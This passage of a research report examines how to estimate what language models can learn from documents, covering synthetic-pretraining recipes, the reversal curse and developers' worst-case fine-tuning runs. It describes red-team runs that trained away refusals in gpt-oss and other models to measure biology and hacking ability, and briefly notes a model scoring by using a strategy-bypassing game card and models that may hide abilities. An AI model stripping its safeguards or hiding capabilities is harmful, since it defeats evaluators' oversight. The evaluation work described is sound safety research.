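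This matters for estimates of what a model could learn because copying patterns from examples is a narrower ability than following an explanation. A model that relies on examples should do worse with target text that states general principles and leaves the reader to apply them. Someone who knew this could improve the result with little effort by collecting worked examples and leaving out the textbook.

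Adding reference material to the prompt did not always help. For six of the languages, GPT-4 Turbo translated into English best without any. Hus and Anastasopoulos suspect that the model had already learned these languages in pretraining. A team that always included all its reference material would have underestimated the model on those six.

A specialised translation system trained on many sentence pairs beat the best prompt for most of the languages it supported. That system had far more text to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether prompting or training makes better use of the same text. The prompt results are old, come from a single model, and are only lower bounds. The experiments cost about $15,000.

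### Learning a game from its rulebook

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests how well a model learns to play an obscure board game, a skill that takes both reading and practice. The player explores a wilderness and completes missions. The model gets a condensed rulebook in its prompt and can open the full rules and a glossary. It plays ten games and takes notes, but its weights don't change. Only the better of its last two games counts, scored out of 21 possible objectives.

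A high score could come from general skill at games, so Epoch AI also gives each model a short run of only two games and tells it to do well immediately. The difference between the long and short runs measures what the model gained from practice. At the end of July 2026, this difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three.

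Total scores rose as well. Early models scored well below an expert player no matter how often they played. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have averaged above the median human score and have occasionally matched the best players. GPT-6 Astra first reached these scores partly by using one card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. The best human participant also used this card. Epoch AI then banned the card and used scores obtained without it.

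The results depend heavily on when the software replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when this happened at 250,000 tokens rather than close to the model's context limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. No single setting would have shown both models at their best, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn this way.

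### From one document to the web

In all of these tests, the experimenters choose what the model reads, whereas a model with a search tool chooses for itself. It writes a query, software runs it and puts the results in the context window, and the model opens the pages that look useful. It can then use what it has read to write a better query. An agent, a model that takes many such steps towards a goal, can continue for hours, keep notes and give parts of the work to other copies of itself.

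Search makes the task harder because an agent has to find the right document before it can use it. If it finds the document 80% of the time and then uses it correctly 60% of the time, it succeeds in 48% of cases, compared with 60% if it is given the document. CL-bench deliberately leaves out the search step, and Wei and colleagues did the same when they adapted a set of browsing tasks by moving the necessary evidence into the prompt. But search also makes the task easier, because an agent that doesn't understand a paper can look for a simpler explanation, a worked example or a correction, none of which a fixed prompt offers. Some developers also use reinforcement learning to make a model better at browsing before they test it.

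When Dou and colleagues examined the effect of input length, every model they looked at solved fewer tasks as the input grew longer. An agent that gathers fifty papers may therefore use each one less well than it would use a single paper. Summaries save space but can drop details that a later step needs. These are limits of current methods, and a better way to choose and condense documents could overcome them without changing the model's weights.

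Search also changes the target text $T$ in the definition of acquirable capability from 500 papers to everything the tool can reach, which keeps growing after the test. The same model can therefore become more capable next year if somebody publishes a clearer tutorial. The results of a test with search apply only to the web as it was on the day of the test and to models with similar access.

### The objection that people can read public text themselves

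Discussing their own open-book result, O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool would let a model find dangerous information, people could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. On this view, a high open-book score shows only that the information was available.

The objection is convincing for looking up facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their questions so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the abstract, so someone who has the abstract hardly needs a model. The objection is less convincing when the task is to find the right text among thousands, translate it, or apply its rules to a new case. A person could in principle learn Kalamang from the same grammar book, but a full grammar can be a couple of hundred pages long, and few people would finish it in an afternoon.

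What matters for risk is therefore the gain over a person who already has a search engine:

$$G = S(\text{person} + \text{search} + \text{model}) - S(\text{person} + \text{search}).$$

Suppose a model with search scores 75% on each of two tests. On the first, people with a search engine score 70% without the model and 80% with it, a gain of 10 points. On the second, which covers a harder subject, the same people score 20% without the model and 75% with it, a gain of 55 points. The model's own score is the same on both tests, so testing the model alone can't determine $G$.

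The gain also depends on who uses the model and how much time they have. A model that helps a beginner a great deal may do little for an expert. When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it said it was concerned about the model helping people with "basic STEM backgrounds", meaning some training in science or engineering. A beginner with a year to study the public documents might eventually do as well without the model, but if they had only a week, the model could make a large difference.

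Researchers could directly measure how much a model helps people by randomly assigning them to work with a search engine alone or with a search engine and a model, and giving both groups the same tasks and time. In a board-game study with part of this design, Epoch AI paid 15 people, 13 of whom stayed in the study, to learn the game with nearly the same information and interface as the models. The results can be used to compare models with people, but they don't show how much a model helps, because no participant played with a model's help.

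The group without the model is hard to arrange because many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results. If participants in that group read those answers, the trial measures the gain from one AI system over another. If the experimenters block them, it measures the gain over the web as people used it several years ago. Both comparisons are reasonable, but for the same model, the first could show almost no gain and the second a large one.

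## Experiments in training a model on a small body of text

A user who doesn't want to supply documents with every prompt can train the model on them instead. The model then has to answer from its weights. How much it retains from a few hundred documents depends heavily on the recipe, meaning how the trainer turns the documents into training examples and configures the training run. In one comparison of recipes on the same Wikipedia pages, a model answered 16% of the test questions after the simplest recipe and 66% after the best.

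### Why plain training on a few documents works poorly

The simplest method is to continue pretraining on the unmodified documents. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. On 4,609 multiple-choice questions about these texts, the trained model scored lower than the original model's 39.5%. They suggest that training heavily on such a narrow set of texts harmed the model's general command of English, and that the documents expressed each fact in too few ways. Pretraining data may contain hundreds or thousands of different sentences expressing a well-known fact, while a specialist book may state its main result only once.

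Invented facts make a cleaner test because they can't have been in the model's earlier training data. For *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write overviews, product catalogues and financial reports for 23 fictional companies. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered none of the 690 questions about the companies before plain training on these documents, and 4.2% afterward. Training on 100 rewordings of each document raised the score only to 17.7%.

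Plain training can make a model better at predicting a text without teaching it the contents, as in the PubMed experiments on filtered models. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) updated the weights of several open models as they read a long book, which lowered their loss on the rest of the book by 5% to 8%. But on eight benchmarks, such updates recovered none of the accuracy that models lost when Saka cut most of a document from the prompt. In another test, models recalled 30% of facts after plain training on them and 80% when the facts were in the prompt. The training also lowered their scores on school mathematics problems by more than 36 points.

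### Synthetic continued pretraining

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model write a large and varied body of text about the documents, then train on that. Their method, EntiGraph, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For many pairs and triples of entities, it rereads the document and writes a new text about how they are related.
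3. Llama 3 8B trains on the new texts for two passes, with some ordinary web text mixed in to preserve its general abilities.
4. The trained model answers questions without seeing the documents.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short article can produce a lot of text. The 1.3 million original tokens became 455 million. Closed-book accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. By the guessing formula used earlier, the share of answers the model knew rose from about 19% to 42%. Without this training, the same model scored 60.4% when a retrieval system searched the documents and put relevant passages in its prompt. Training therefore gave 80% of the gain that retrieval did.

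The generated texts should contain no facts beyond those in the documents, so it may seem odd that they help. Yang and colleagues explain it with a model that memorises every relation it reads and infers nothing. If one chapter connects a sailor to a ship and another connects the ship to a port, this model knows both links but not the one between the sailor and the port. A generated text about the sailor and the port states it outright. After $t$ generated texts, the share of relations that the model knows is approximately

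$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share that the documents state directly, and $C$ is the further share that a reader could deduce from them. A fraction $\mu_k$ of the deducible relations each have probability $a_k$ of appearing in any one generated text. Suppose this probability is 1% for half of the deducible relations and 0.01% for the other half. After 100 texts, the model has seen 63% of the first half and 1% of the second. After 10,000, it has seen all of the first half and 63% of the second.

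With many different probabilities, the curve rises steeply at first, then gains about the same number of points each time the amount of text doubles, and finally flattens. The measured scores followed the middle part of this curve up to 455 million tokens. Yang and colleagues predict the plateau but did not reach it. That plateau would be the limit of this one recipe, for a model that never combines two facts by itself.

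### The same documents under different recipes

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of training recipes in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. Their own method has a model read each document, propose ways to study it, such as drawing a timeline or inventing quiz questions, and write training text following each suggestion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps with each recipe and asked it obscure questions about a set of Wikipedia pages. Every recipe that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

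| Recipe | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7% |
| Repeating the pages | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading, without knowing the kind of test | 63% |
| Active Reading, knowing the kind of test | 66% |
| No further training, with the right page in the prompt | 66% |

Some of these gains may be elicitation, because the model had probably seen the same Wikipedia pages in pretraining. That isn't a concern with the fictional companies, and recipes mattered just as much there. EntiGraph reached 53.5% on them, and Knowledge-Instruct, which Ovadia and colleagues introduced, reached 81.8%. In Knowledge-Instruct, a language model lists the entities in each document and extracts every fact it can find about them, then makes further passes to catch any it missed. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, removes duplicates and paraphrases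 what remains. Each paraphrase then becomes the answer to a templated request for a fact about the entity. These examples resemble the test more closely than EntiGraph's essays do, so part of the 28-point lead may come from practice with the format.

Simple prompts can do as well as elaborate pipelines. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts to generate study material such as mind maps, case studies and teacher's explanations. It compared them with SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write more useful study material. SEAL did better when each passage had only a few generated texts. But its texts became repetitive, and at 120 million tokens it scored 74%, compared with 91% for the seven prompts.

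In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training on generated questions alone or generated documents alone led to performance that levelled off below that of retrieval. With an equal mixture of the two, performance kept improving up to 700 million tokens and surpassed retrieval. The researchers suggest that the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions also teach the model how to recall them. In support of this, they report that adding questions about unrelated medical records helped a model answer questions about stories. Their best method also focuses each generated document on a particular question.

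The next table compares the trained models with models that had no such training but were given the documents, or passages retrieved from them. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Recipe | Documents | Generated text | Trained, closed-book | Untrained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 265 articles and short books | 455 million tokens | 56.2% | 60.4% |
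| Knowledge-Instruct | News articles | Paraphrased facts | 56.5% | 70.7% |
| Active Reading | Wikipedia pages | 4 billion words | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| SPA | 200 Wikipedia passages | 120 million tokens | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Synthetic Mixed Training | 265 articles and short books | 700 million tokens | 68.2% | 65.3% |

Training can therefore produce a higher score than an open-book test. The 8-billion-parameter models still did not get everything out of the documents, since a 70-billion-parameter model answered 91% of Lin and colleagues' questions when it had the right Wikipedia page in its prompt.

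No recipe was best in every experiment. Active Reading easily beat generated questions in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but it scored slightly below them when Tang and colleagues tested both on the 265 articles and books. Han and colleagues found that generated questions worked better than three kinds of generated documents when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the text. They suspect that Lin and colleagues' questions did worse because the answers came without explanations. The subset of Tang and colleagues' seven prompts that did best on one test did slightly worse than the full set on another.

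### What the generated text costs and where its facts come from

Han and colleagues estimate the computation for their largest run with a standard approximation. If a model with $M$ parameters writes $D$ tokens and a model with $N$ parameters trains on them, the number of operations is about

$$2MD + 6ND.$$

Generating 700 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes $9.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes $3.4 \times 10^{19}$. Together, that is 18.5 hours on one H100 chip, assuming that the chip always runs at its advertised peak. If a real run took five times as long and the chip cost $3 an hour, the total would still be under $300. That would fit within the $1,000 budget in the invented example, although finding the recipe took many more runs than using it.

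Larger models need less generated text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much text as the original documents contain, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, because they trained the models in this comparison on only about 50 times as much.

The model that writes the study material also affects what an experiment measures. GPT-4 scored 51% on the questions about the 265 articles and books without being shown them, so it may have added facts from its own training to the texts it wrote for EntiGraph. Similarly, if a model trained on the withheld subject writes the study material for a filtered model, the filtered model might learn facts that the target text doesn't contain. One way to avoid this is to have the filtered model write its own study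 material. Tang and colleagues had their model do this for the 200 Wikipedia passages, and its score rose from 31% to 91%.

### The reversal curse

Models often use a fact less flexibly after training on it than after reading it in the prompt. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by training GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the name always came first in training, the model could produce the description from the name 50% of the time. It almost never produced the name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. When the description came first in training, the model produced the right name from the description 97% of the time but failed in the other direction.

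Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes and training settings, a question-and-answer format, and extra facts shown in both orders, but none of these helped models reverse a statement they had been trained on. Models could easily reverse the statement when it was in the prompt. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

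Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in its prompt and through fine-tuning. The model got nearly all the reversed questions right with the whole celebrity dataset in its prompt, but almost none after plain fine-tuning. The researchers then had a model rewrite the training sentences, including in reverse, and draw inferences that connected different documents. Fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well as putting the original facts in the prompt, and often worked better on a richer set of facts about imaginary categories.

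The difference between reading and training was sometimes smaller. In that richer set, plain fine-tuning reversed some facts correctly, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. Both methods did poorly when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact.

Other remedies also train the model to produce the missing half of the fact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each sentence and trained a Gemma model to restore them. This raised its accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from near zero to 45%, but accuracy stayed at zero if they never hid the name. The model's internal activity suggested that it stored the two directions as separate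 facts.

These methods gave the model practice at producing A from B, but may not have taught it to infer that if A is B, then B is A. This distinction doesn't affect an estimate of what a model could learn, provided that the budget covers the extra text. Someone who had concluded from the 2023 experiments that fine-tuning can't teach a model to answer reversed questions would have set the estimate far too low.

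### Whether reading and training add up

Several of these studies also gave the documents to the trained model, and the combination usually beat training or reading alone. On questions about long clinical documents, Han and colleagues' Llama model scored 71% after training, 70% with retrieval and 80% with both. In five other pairings of model and test, training plus retrieval beat retrieval alone by 1.4 to 8.6 points.

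The gains from training and retrieval overlap, so adding them together overestimates the combined gain. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training alone added 16.7 points and retrieval alone added 20.9, but using both added 23.1, less than their sum of 37.6.

A poor training method can make a model worse at reading. When Ovadia and colleagues gave Llama the right news articles, it scored 70.7% without training, 66.1% after plain training on the articles and 80.0% after Knowledge-Instruct. *New News* (2025), which tested models of several sizes, reports that putting the documents in the prompt during training almost completely prevented learning, an effect it names "contextual shadowing". A likely reason is that the model can copy the answer from the prompt, so training has little to correct.

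### What a failed training run can show

A low score after training may reflect a bad setting rather than a limit on what the model can learn. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained adapters on 99 documents and found that doubling the adapter's rank lowered the share of answers recalled from 55% to 47%. A count of cut-off tokens ruled out lost text as the cause. The cause was a learning rate carried over from the smaller adapter, and halving it raised the score to 62%. These were single runs by one researcher on a small model.

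Lin and colleagues found a similar problem at a larger scale. When they added 16 times as many Wikipedia pages, the model recalled far fewer facts from the original ones. They restored the score by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary text, while keeping the number of training steps on the original pages the same.

The generated text may also leave out facts the model is tested on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, checked this for articles containing at least 100 facts. Two standard rewriting methods included 61% and 67% of the facts in their output, often dropping table rows, exact dates and minor names. A method that first extracted the facts and then wrote about each one included 83%. If a withheld paper's key result is one number in a table, a fluent rewrite may omit it from the model's training text.

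The training method also matters. In context distillation, a copy of the model that can't see the document (the student) is trained to match the outputs of a copy that can (the teacher). *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this worked better on two sets of questions about documents when the student wasn't trained on its own answers. The student is unlikely to produce facts it hasn't learned yet, so training on its own answers gives it few chances to learn them. Reinforcement learning failed to store Tan and colleagues' random secrets for much the same reason.

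A report of a negative result should therefore state who or what wrote the training text, how much there was, which facts it covered, which learning rates the team tried and how it asked the questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 16% of the questions after repeated training on the pages, but another recipe reached 66%, so the first result didn't show that the model couldn't learn them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lagged after 305 million tokens, but they were trained on passages from the papers rather than on generated questions and explanations, so a newer recipe might close the gap sooner.

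Reruns should also become easier, because language models can now do some of the recipe design. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well they write training examples that teach later facts to a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on English text published before 1931. It uses 1,000 facts, 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. *Internalizer* (2026) trains a network to turn a document into an adapter, with no training run for each new document. With these adapters, a model correctly predicted 85% of the tokens in documents of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 63% without them. That measures how well the model reproduces a text, so the adapters would still need testing with a closed-book exam.

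## Developers' worst-case training runs

Most of the document-training experiments above used models with about 8 billion parameters and budgets that a small team could afford. A developer about to publish the weights of a much larger model can't withdraw the model once others have copied it, and has to consider what people with far more money could achieve with it. To estimate this, the developer can do a worst-case training run, in which it trains the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and then tests it.

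OpenAI ran worst-case training on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model's weights in August 2025, and its study remains the most detailed public example. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier developers had mostly reported how often a released model refused unsafe requests, which is little help in judging a model that anyone can retrain. They trained one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking. Both scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly every test.

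### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, since an attacker who could do that wouldn't need OpenAI's weights.

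Even the low end of that budget, $1 million, is a thousand times the $1,000 allowed in the earlier invented example of the 500 papers. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much compute their runs used, so the study doesn't show what someone could achieve with $1,000, a budget available to far more people.

OpenAI played the attacker using the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models. That makes it more plausible that the testers were at least as good as any likely misuser, which Barnett and Thiergart say an upper bound must assume. But the study assumes that the attacker works alone. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, notes that the review excluded cases where somebody else does the expensive work. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the new weights, which an attacker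 could then train further.

### Removing refusals, then training on tasks

The released model refuses many dangerous requests, so Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. This stage is elicitation because it gets the model to use knowledge it already has.

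They then trained gpt-oss on tasks in each field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while reasoning about questions from public and internal datasets, including WMDP. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

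OpenAI did not try to maximise gpt-oss's ability to do AI research, the third risk the company tracks. It argued that the model had already trained on many such tasks and that a little more training was unlikely to add much. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI didn't test it with a training run.

### Results in biology

The table compares the fine-tuned biology model with human experts and o3. The expert figures come from the study and from the model card OpenAI published with gpt-oss.

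| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological risk | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two | About equal |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below |
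| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below |

A "strong individual" here is an expert at the 80th percentile. On the questions about practical know-how, Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3, but o3 ranks first in the model card. This may be because they tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card's results are for the released version.

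The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any. After fine-tuning, it beat the experts, so the zero had greatly understated its capability.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and adding the browser. In this report's terms, that is mostly elicitation and in-context study. The run therefore provides less evidence than one might expect from its budget about how much biology the model could learn and then recall without looking it up.

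SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model that also had a browser. After a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio judged that the fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 and gave less thorough answers.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead over other open models varied by test. Kimi K2 did about as well on practical know-how without any fine-tuning by OpenAI, and three other models were within the margin of error on the long written answers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where even the original gpt-oss had beaten the other models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability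 to what people could already download.

### Results in hacking

OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. By this measure, fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored three points lower than o3.

Removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser were the main sources of improvement in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks. It had a browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. gpt-oss had already had extensive training in such skills, and training on 264 more puzzles did little to improve them.

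A harder test required the model to carry out an operation from start to finish in each of five simulated computer networks. Every model scored zero without hints. A test that no model passes can't show whether training helped, and it is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 per network, a model that succeeds in 9% of attempts would fail all 30 about 6% of the time. Given 12 attempts, the same model would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time.

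### Voting, retries and other methods that added little

Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and its most common answer becomes its final answer. Voting did not improve the score on the practical know-how questions.

Voting removes random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. With 25 votes, the chance of a correct result rises to about 85% on the first question and falls to about 15% on the second, so the average stays at 50%. Human experts gained more from pooling their answers. Their most common answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 63% for a strong individual. Different people probably make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of one model.

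For hacking, the researchers tried supervised training on successful solutions written by a predecessor of o3. They also had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts can help more if somebody is willing to make enough of them. To estimate how many, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of challenges solved within $k$ attempts:

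$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for retries tending to fail in the same way. If $p$ is 10%, 100 attempts almost guarantee success when they are independent ($\alpha = 1$), but give only a 65% chance of at least one success when $\alpha$ is 0.5. With the fitted values, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

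The figure of 367 attempts is uncertain, because OpenAI's standard test made only 16 attempts per challenge. If the curve is based on those, it extrapolates to more than twenty times as many attempts as were tested. The estimate does show that the budget should include the number of attempts. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make 367, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

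### Halving the biology data

OpenAI reduced several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half but did not do the same for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better in biology. They trained it not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss. The two models then reached similar scores, so the reduction had no visible effect.

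*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a case where filtering was ineffective. But halving a dataset is much milder than filtering out a subject. A fact that appears in 200 documents would still appear in about 100. If a model's score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the text, as it did over part of the range in Yang and colleagues' experiments, halving the text would lower the score by that amount. A drop of two points would be hard to detect on tests with margins of error of several points. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, by contrast, caught nearly all of the relevant documents.

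The two OpenAI models were also less closely matched than the filtered and unfiltered models in the earlier studies. They may differ in size, other training data and training methods, and any of these differences could have made up for a small loss in biology.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is plausible for the halved datasets, where restoring the missing half would only double the data. It is less convincing for the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed with a separate filter, because the researchers list restoring them as one way to get further gains.

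### Lower bounds, comparisons and ceilings

Allowing for sampling error, each score from the fine-tuned models is a lower bound on what the assumed attacker could reach. OpenAI's model card describes the capture-the-flag results as probable lower bounds because better software or elicitation could raise them. The same reasoning applies to the biology tests, yet the card describes those as designed to measure "upper-bound capabilities".

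The experiments on small bodies of text suggest that Wallace and colleagues could have reached higher scores by turning a collection of biology papers into study material and training the model on it. Such methods raised scores greatly in other studies. Wallace and colleagues instead relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which stored none of the random secrets in Tan and colleagues' experiments and can also fail to bring out an ability that a model hides. They tried supervised training on worked solutions only for hacking, where it didn't help. The browser partly makes up for the lack of training on biology papers, but only if the necessary facts are online and the model finds them.

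They also acknowledge that their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and that the software around the model was simple. For example, it didn't divide a long task among several copies of the model, a method that had improved results in other studies of hacking. Most of the tests were also harmless proxies for steps that might hold an attacker back. A low score suggests that the model lacks an important skill, but a high score doesn't show that it could complete a dangerous project.

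The comparison with existing open models is more useful for a release decision because it estimates how much this model would add to what people already have. But it compares a lower bound for gpt-oss with a lower bound for each rival. For example, if the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 60% and an untrained rival scored 57%, the measured gap would be 3 points. If better methods could add 3 points to gpt-oss and a first round of fine-tuning could add 5 to the rival, the real gap would be 1 point. Since OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, the rivals probably had more room to improve. That supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little, though the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

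The comparison with o3 was meant to show that the model was below "High", a level in OpenAI's policy that in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a weaker model should be below it too. METR found this reasoning hard to check because OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the level. o3 had beaten the experts on every biology test except ProtocolQA, one of four, so the judgment about o3 seemed to depend heavily on that benchmark. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them.

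The outside review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from its three outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. OpenAI declined to apply one method, which picks the best of several answers, to every test because it expected only small gains. Its experiments with similar methods in hacking make that expectation reasonable, but they don't show whether the gains would also be small in biology.

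Some safety guidance gives such runs more weight than this evidence supports. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that tests in which evaluators modify the model provide "tighter upper bounds". A successful modification raises the lower bound on what the model can be trained to do, but it gives an upper bound only if no attacker will do better than the testers. An attacker with newer training methods could do better a year after the release, when the developer can no longer change the released weights.

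### Fine-tuned tests since gpt-oss

Few developers had published anything similar by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten leading open-weight developers, as of October that year. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported results from tests that modified the model. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results.

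A later example comes from Thinking Machines, which released Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company reports that it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related knowledge and hacking. It found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open models offered.

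Thinking Machines doesn't disclose the training data, compute or scores for its "refusal-suppressed variants". Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives results for more than 20 other benchmarks but only one sentence on these variants, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats that sentence. Readers therefore can't tell how much the fine-tuning changed, or how close the models came to the company's limit for release.

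The company also describes only removing refusals, with no further training in biology or hacking. This kind of test estimates what the model can already do, not what a determined user could add through further training. For gpt-oss, the extra hacking practice made little difference, but the browser training was one of the main sources of improvement in biology. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for Inkling.

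Government testers have not always removed a model's refusals either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI did not test a version with the trained-in safeguards removed. It measured how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests covered only prompting.

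The lack of training to remove refusals probably affected CAISI's hacking scores less. On a benchmark that asks models to exploit flaws in a browser engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals, so removing refusals might not have raised its score much, though specialised training might have. Even a small change to the prompt, leaving out the instructions that Z.ai recommended, lowered scores on mathematics tests by 5% to 10%.

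Evaluators of closed models often switch off the filters around a model instead of retraining it. CAISI did this for the American models it compared with GLM-5.2, and again in preliminary tests of Kimi K3. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filter off. Both exceeded all of the expert scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets. Switching off a filter lets testers see answers it would have blocked, but doesn't add to the model's knowledge or remove refusals the model learned in training.

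In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that filtering the pretraining data of open protein models was effective and selective, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Protein models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text, so the result may not carry over to language models. It still shows why an evaluator should test a filter both before and after further training.

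Comparisons with existing models also go out of date quickly. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of a closed model released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. Each new release raises the baseline for the next. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points above the last, each increase is small, but the total is 15 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

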